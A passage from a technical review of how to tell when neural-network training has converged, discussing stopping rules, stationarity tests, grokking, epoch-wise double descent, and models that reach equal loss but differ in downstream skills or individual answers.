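Both conditions must continue to hold for another 6% of the run. Jia and colleagues used this rule to mark when three reinforcement-learning runs levelled off. Its result depends on the run's length in the same way, because the remaining gain includes only what happened before the run ended. Applied directly to the example curve from step 1,000 onwards, the rule gives step 38,000 if the run ends at step 100,000 and step 144,000 if it ends at step 1 million.

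Even a real plateau may reflect the training method rather than the model's limits. Jia and colleagues changed how their method divides rewards so that questions the model usually answers correctly have less influence. With this change, scores on mathematics competitions were up to 12.5 points higher than with the standard methods. They trained each configuration only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

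They also tested entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, which often falls as accuracy levels off. In two runs, they raised entropy for 500 steps and then returned to the standard method for another 500, but accuracy ended no higher than in a run without the change.

### Small gradients and decayed learning rates

The rule closest to optimization theory is to stop when the gradient norm falls below some ε. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases...*, used small gradients as evidence of convergence after training rather than as a stopping rule. They trained three language models, with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, for 20 epochs on a corpus of 150 million tokens. The final gradient norms were 0.16, 0.44 and 0.38, and the learning rate had decayed to zero, which they describe as consistent with full convergence.

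Norms of this size are weak evidence. Transformer-XL had a norm of about 0.3 in a run whose gradient did not vanish. Because the norm depends on how the weights are scaled, no single value of ε suits every network. A norm is more informative when compared with earlier ones from the same run, after correcting for weight scale and sampling noise.

Some schedules lower the learning rate to zero whether or not the model has converged. Ivgi and colleagues warn that the change in loss then also tends to zero, which looks like convergence. In the last 1% of a linear decay to zero, the learning rate averages 0.5% of its peak. With gradients of the same size, the weights move about 200 times less than in the same number of steps at the peak rate, so almost any loss curve would look flat.

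The training loss in these runs also decreased throughout, which suggests that longer training would have lowered it further, though this might not have improved performance on new text. The largest model had the lowest training loss, 1.86, but its validation loss was 2.72, higher than the middle-sized model's 2.66. A stopping rule based on validation loss might have ended its run sooner.

### Statistical tests of stationarity

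SGD at a constant learning rate can settle into a fixed distribution while the gradient stays large. Some tests look for this state directly. One step of plain SGD changes the squared length of the weights by −2ηw·g + η²‖g‖², where g is the batch gradient. Once the distribution is fixed, the average change is zero, so

average of w·∇f(w) = (η/2) × average of ‖g‖²

Yaida's fluctuation-dissipation relation applies once stochastic gradient descent has reached a stationary state. For plain SGD without momentum, the average dot product of the weights and the minibatch gradient then equals half the learning rate times the average squared norm of that gradient. A program can track both quantities during training and treat the run as settled when their ratio is close to 1. Yaida used the test to decide when to lower the learning rate in small image classifiers.

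For the loss ½w² with gradient noise of variance 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the left side is 100 at w = 10 and the right side is about 5. Once w only fluctuates around the minimum, both sides average about 0.053. Passing the test means that training has stopped making progress at this learning rate, but a lower rate may still reduce the loss.

The relation is necessary for a fixed distribution but not sufficient, because it only requires the average squared length of the weights to stay constant. This is a serious weakness for weights before a normalization layer. With weight decay, the relation for these weights reduces to the balance between gradient and decay that Defazio measured on ImageNet. The test then detects only that their length has settled, and the loss may still be falling.

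Pflug's older test uses the dot product of successive batch gradients. While the weights are moving steadily downhill, successive gradients point in similar directions and the product is positive on average. Near a minimum, a step often overshoots and the next gradient points the opposite way, which makes the average negative. The test adds up the products after an initial waiting period, and the run counts as settled when the sum falls below zero.

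Noise makes this test unreliable. In the quadratic example at η = 0.1, the average product at the noise floor is −0.053, but individual products have a standard deviation of about 1. Distinguishing this average from zero by two standard errors takes about 1,600 steps. At η = 0.01 it takes about 160,000, although SGD reaches the floor in about 500. The sum can therefore turn negative by chance while the weights are still approaching the minimum.

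Oscillation from a large learning rate can also cause a false positive in Pflug's test. At the edge of stability, successive gradients can point in nearly opposite directions, which makes their inner product negative even though the loss may still be falling over longer periods.

### Comparing methods that learn at different speeds

A fixed budget is easy to state and allows every method the same amount of training, but it can favour the method that learns faster at first. Suppose a second method has the loss 2.08 + 1/t, with t in thousands of steps, while the first still follows 2 + t^(−1/2). After 100,000 steps the second method has the lower loss, 2.09 against 2.10. From about step 130,000 the first method's loss is lower, and its asymptote is lower by 0.08.

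Measuring the time to a target score does not solve this problem, because the answer depends on the target. The second method reaches 2.10 in half the time the first takes, but it never reaches 2.05. Time to target works better when the required quality is known in advance. The industry benchmark MLPerf, for example, compares computer systems by how quickly they train a given model to a set accuracy. If evaluations are noisy, one lucky result can end the measurement too early. Reaching the target also doesn't show how much better the model could become.

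*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) gives a real example of a ranking that changed. They trained a Qwen model for 40 epochs with each of the different ways they compared of scoring how well a document matches a search query. With 82,000 training examples, ordinary cosine similarity scored 54.4 on a search benchmark and a variant that keeps the length of the query vector scored 49.6. With 503,000 examples, cosine similarity scored 58.3 and the variant scored 60.6. The larger dataset also meant about six times as many training steps, so the reversal could come from more data, longer training or both.

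Jeon and colleagues replaced a fixed budget with their patience rule to tell whether two methods differed in learning speed or in the final level they reached. Their models predict missing cells in tables. One method trained the model to predict only the missing values, while the other also trained it to predict the network's internal representation of those cells. Earlier comparisons had stopped at 20,000 steps, when the values-only model's validation error was 0.504. That error eventually levelled off at 0.418. Both methods used schedule-free training, so learning-rate decay could not have flattened the curves.

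| | Values only | Values and representations |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the rule stopped the run | 178,500 | 253,750 |
| Training time | 24.8 hours | 41.3 hours |
| Final validation error | 0.418 | 0.436 |
| Mean accuracy on 115 classification datasets | 81.5% | 80.9% |

After 20,000 steps, the combined method was better on 22 of the classification datasets and worse on 80. When both runs had stopped under the patience rule, it was better on 32 and worse on 70. The short budget had exaggerated its disadvantage but had not changed the ranking. When Jeon and colleagues repeated the values-only run with the same random seed, the two copies split the datasets 51 to 49, so the final difference between methods is larger than this noise. The comparison used only one seed per method, so how much the result would vary between seeds is unknown.

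An absolute threshold can also put a slower method at a disadvantage. Suppose a method follows the example curve at half the speed, so that its loss is 2 + (t/2)^(−1/2). If training stops when the loss falls by less than 0.002 in 20,000 steps, the slower method stops about 0.073 above the asymptote and the original stops 0.057 above it. The slower method then looks worse, although both approach the same loss. The rule used by Kocmi and colleagues avoids this error because its window grows with the run, so both methods stop at the same loss.

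The choice of which quantity to monitor matters as much as the threshold. In one of the earlier runs by Jeon and colleagues, the network collapsed and gave nearly the same internal representation for every input. The representations became trivial to predict, and the loss term for predicting them fell to 0.008, compared with 0.22 in the successful run. A stopping rule based on that term would have favoured the collapsed network. The failure was visible in the error in the predicted values, which rose from 0.75 to 0.94, about what a constant prediction would give.

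### What to report and how to check a plateau

Anyone who calls a run converged should give enough detail for others to apply the same rule:

- the quantity monitored, the data used to measure it and the interval between evaluations
- the threshold, the patience in steps and how the program updates the best value
- the learning-rate schedule and the rate at which the run stopped
- the maximum budget, and whether the run reached it
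- which weights were kept, and how much the result varied between runs

Practitioners can also check a plateau with fairly little extra compute. They can save the weights when the stopping rule ends the run, then continue training from them twice, once at the same learning rate and once at a lower one, such as one tenth as large.

| Loss at the same rate | Loss at the lower rate | Likely explanation |
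|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls or stays flat | The rule stopped the run too early |
| Stays flat | Falls | Noise or oscillation was keeping the loss up |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | The loss has settled at both rates, at least for the length of the test |

The continuation has to be long enough to show a slow decline. On the example curve, 10% more training after step 69,000 lowers the loss by only 0.006, which noise could hide, but doubling the run lowers it by 0.035. If noise is the cause, the copy at the lower rate can be shorter, and in the quadratic example 200 steps were enough to show the drop.

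If the learning rate had already decayed to nearly zero, both copies should start from weights saved before the decay. Tracking the training loss also helps, because a training loss that keeps falling while the validation loss stays flat can be an early sign of overfitting.

Two flat curves still do not prove that the weights are near a minimum. If the weights are near a saddle like the one in the three-weight network described earlier, the curves for both copies could stay flat for tens of thousands of steps.

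## What keeps changing after the loss levels off

What a network computes can still change after its loss meets every test for a plateau. In several controlled experiments, accuracy on new data, performance on other tasks, or individual answers kept changing while the loss stayed flat.

### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found it in small transformers trained to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers that differ by a multiple of 97 count as equal. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained the network on half of the 9,312 division equations.

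The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the equations, which were held out for validation, it showed little sign of learning until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so early stopping would have ended training before the network learned to divide.

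The delay before generalization depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a task about permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies it by between five and eight. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rose almost together. Some operations never generalized before the runs ended, even with 95% of the table, so a long plateau does not guarantee a later jump in validation accuracy.

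The division run used no weight decay. In the permutation task, training with weight decay needed less than half as much data to generalize within 100,000 steps as training with most other changes to the method.

A model with two weights shows how weight decay can create such a delay. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has one training input, (1, 0), and one test input, (1, 1), both labeled 1. Because x₂ is 0 in the training input, only weight decay changes w₂. From w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, w₁ comes within ½ of its target in 7 steps, but w₂ takes about 30,000 steps to fall below ½. If an answer within ½ of the label counts as right, test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% at that point, although w₂ has been shrinking smoothly. Doubling λ halves the delay, and starting w₂ below ½ removes it.

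*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a richer model that also has a useful feature and irrelevant ones. Even after the model has learned the useful feature, remnants of the irrelevant ones can delay good test accuracy or prevent it. The analysis also covers grokking without weight decay, which the two-weight example cannot produce.

### What happens during the delay

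In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They used full-batch AdamW to train it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and adds numbers by adding their angles. It then scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 for the right answer. A single frequency k barely separates the candidates. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies. At k = 35, another of the five, the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

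Nanda and colleagues then went back through training and measured the loss both with these five frequencies removed from the outputs and with only these five left in.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Training loss without the five | Loss with only the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
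| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Flat | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test loss curves were flat while the network replaced memorized answers with a general method. The training loss had converged for practical purposes, but the weights had not, since their total squared size was still falling. The test loss was still far from its eventual limit. A gradient test would probably have missed the change too, because the training loss was near zero.

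Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, since the general method needs smaller weights than memorization. Their networks did not grok without some form of regularization. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) supports this account with a reverse experiment. When networks that had already generalized continued training on a smaller dataset, test accuracy often fell to nearly zero, because memorizing a few examples takes smaller weights than the general method.

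The division run is awkward for this account because it had no weight decay, though its noisy batch gradients may have acted as a regularizer. The main rival explanation does not need weight decay. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the network first behaves like a very wide one, whose tangent kernel hardly changes. It fits the training data with the features it happened to start with, and only later learns better ones. They expect a delay when three conditions hold:

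- The initial features suit the task badly.
- The dataset is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- The network starts in the regime where features barely change.

Researchers can test this account by rescaling the network. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) reports that smaller starting weights or a scaled-down output remove the delay in various settings. Both explanations can be right, because weight decay can speed up the move to better features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a quick fit followed by a slow drift among perfect fits, and notes that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and less sharply. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says it is still unclear whether weight size causes the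 delay or only changes along with it.

Grokking seems to be uncommon in ordinary training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had to induce it on images, text and molecules, and they could eliminate it on the arithmetic tasks.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Large language models train on most of their text about once, so they do not first fit a fixed training set and then generalize. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining therefore have to redefine it.

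Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training sample as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value, and they measured benchmark accuracy after a light round of fine-tuning. They found no delayed jump across the data as a whole, but delays appeared when they paired groups of samples memorized at the same step with groups of similar benchmark questions.

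The grouping produces part of this result. Each group contains the questions that the model began to answer consistently at the same checkpoint, so accuracy on the group has to rise by then. Li and colleagues also found that OLMoE's routing, which sends each input through a few of many subnetworks, kept becoming more uniform after the loss on a sample had flattened. Their routing measures correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or more in absolute value, much more consistently than the loss did. But with at most ten checkpoints, almost anything that changes steadily would correlate with rising accuracy.

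Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear whether pretraining caused the delays. They tested models of 35 to 130 million weights without fine-tuning, using pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. They separated pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from pairs whose key phrase had not. On five grammatical patterns, accuracy reached 80% earlier for the phrases that had appeared. Splitting the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a long delay.

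A sixth pattern met the initial selection criteria but showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Phrases that occur in the training text may also contain more common words, and random splits do not control for this. More importantly, the experiment covers only the first 2,000 steps, when a language model's loss is normally still falling quickly. It shows that models handle familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but not that they keep learning to generalize after the loss has converged.

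### Epoch-wise double descent

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises as the network overfits, then falls again. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows the standard demonstration, in which ResNet-18 trains on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis of linear models that traces the effect to label noise and to features the model learns at different speeds.

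A small calculation shows how these two causes work together. Let q be the share of a feature that the model has yet to learn. The expected test error from that feature is

s²q² + n²(1 − q)²

where s² is the error from ignoring the feature and n² the error from fitting it completely to noisy labels. Suppose a fast feature has s² = n² = 1 and q shrinks by 1% per step, while a slow one has s² = 1, no noise, and q shrinks by 0.001% per step. The total error starts at 2, drops to 1.5 at step 69, climbs back to almost 2 by step 700, and finally approaches 1. It does not beat its early minimum until about step 35,000, so a patience rule would have to wait some 500 times as long as the run had lasted.

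If the slow feature matters less, with s² = 0.3, the error is 0.8 at step 69 and 1.0 at the end, so early stopping gives the better model. Early stopping therefore gives a worse model only if learning the slow feature reduces the error by more than fitting noise in the fast one increases it. In both versions, the training loss is still falling at the early minimum, so neither training loss nor held-out performance has converged.

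In practice the later minimum is often no better. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) says that, empirically, the second descent does not reach a lower test error than the first. The division task is an extreme exception. Its validation loss also fell a second time, but its accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect.

Epoch-wise double descent does not appear in every long run. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports it for large classifiers trained on 7 million simulated collisions with unequal class sizes, but not for the same models trained on 800,000 collisions with equal class sizes. The datasets differ in size as well as balance, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that a related effect, in which test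 error rises and then falls as models get larger, generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. The epoch-wise form is also unlikely when training makes a single pass over the data, because this seldom leads to overfitting.

### Equal loss, different skills

A language model's held-out loss can converge while its usefulness for other tasks still changes. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* using artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. On text from a random grammar, that minimum was 3.196. A model with 235 million weights reached 3.204 with ordinary training, and a version trained to be bad at other tasks reached 3.206. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal representations scored 89.9% with the ordinary model and 83.1% with the other version.

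Accuracy on such tasks also kept rising after the loss had converged, by 1.6 and 4.0 points in two experiments. Over the same period, the loss surface around the weights became flatter. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient noise that remains when text is not fully predictable. When the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the covariance of this noise equals the Hessian. In the earlier example of a passage that continues with "yes" or "no" equally often, both are ¼. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and SGD slowly drifts along the set of minima towards flatter ones.

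Their theorem assumes that SGD starts at a global minimum and that all the minima form a smooth, connected surface. Real language models do not normally get this close to the minimum loss, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many steps.

Models trained on real text can also differ at nearly equal loss. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the gradient that AdamW uses so that training favours weights at which the gradients from different batches point in similar directions. They reason that if one set of weights is nearly the best for every source of training text, it should also suit a new source.

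| Result for a model with 3 billion weights | AdamW | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 37.1% | 40.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44% | 59% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average loss on benchmark answers | 1.633 | 1.601 |

The last row matters for anyone judging convergence. The pretraining loss hid the difference, but a loss measured on the relevant tasks revealed it.

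Other comparisons support this. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but slightly worse benchmark scores. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that models with similar losses, differing only in pretraining weight decay, sometimes had different accuracy after fine-tuning.

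Such mismatches seem most likely when the architecture or training method changes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that when models of different sizes were trained on new, repeated or paraphrased text, their benchmark results all fell on one curve as a function of validation loss, so the loss alone was enough to predict performance. Small gaps in loss may still mean little. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million weights differed by 0.017 in validation loss and scored 41.7% and 42.0% on average, and most of the differences on single tasks were within noise.

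Flatness may help to choose between models with equal loss, but the evidence outside artificial text is modest. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared pairs of fine-tuned models with losses within 0.01 of each other. The flatter model scored higher on the fine-tuning task in 57 to 77% of pairs. In a small sample of eight checkpoints from two training methods, flatness was also better than loss at predicting how models ranked on following general instructions.

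### Different answers at the same accuracy

Models fine-tuned with different random seeds can match in accuracy and still differ in their predictions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with an extreme case in which two models are each right on 60% of questions, but both are right on only 20%, the minimum possible, and they disagree on all the rest.

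van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured the effect in 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Within each size, the runs differed only in their starting weights and the arrangement of the training text. Their accuracy was generally similar, except in two runs with sudden spikes in the loss. To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. From about step 10,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, κ between runs stayed near 0.5. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, this means that two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

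Longer training at these settings therefore did not make the runs give the same answers. The runs computed different functions with similar held-out accuracy. The results do not show whether much larger models, which get more of these questions right, would disagree as often.

Answers also changed within a single run. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the final one and found that agreement (κ) stayed near 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000, then rose until the end. Part of this rise is inevitable, because the final checkpoint agrees perfectly with itself and the decaying learning rate makes late checkpoints increasingly alike. In all but the largest models, accuracy also dropped at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
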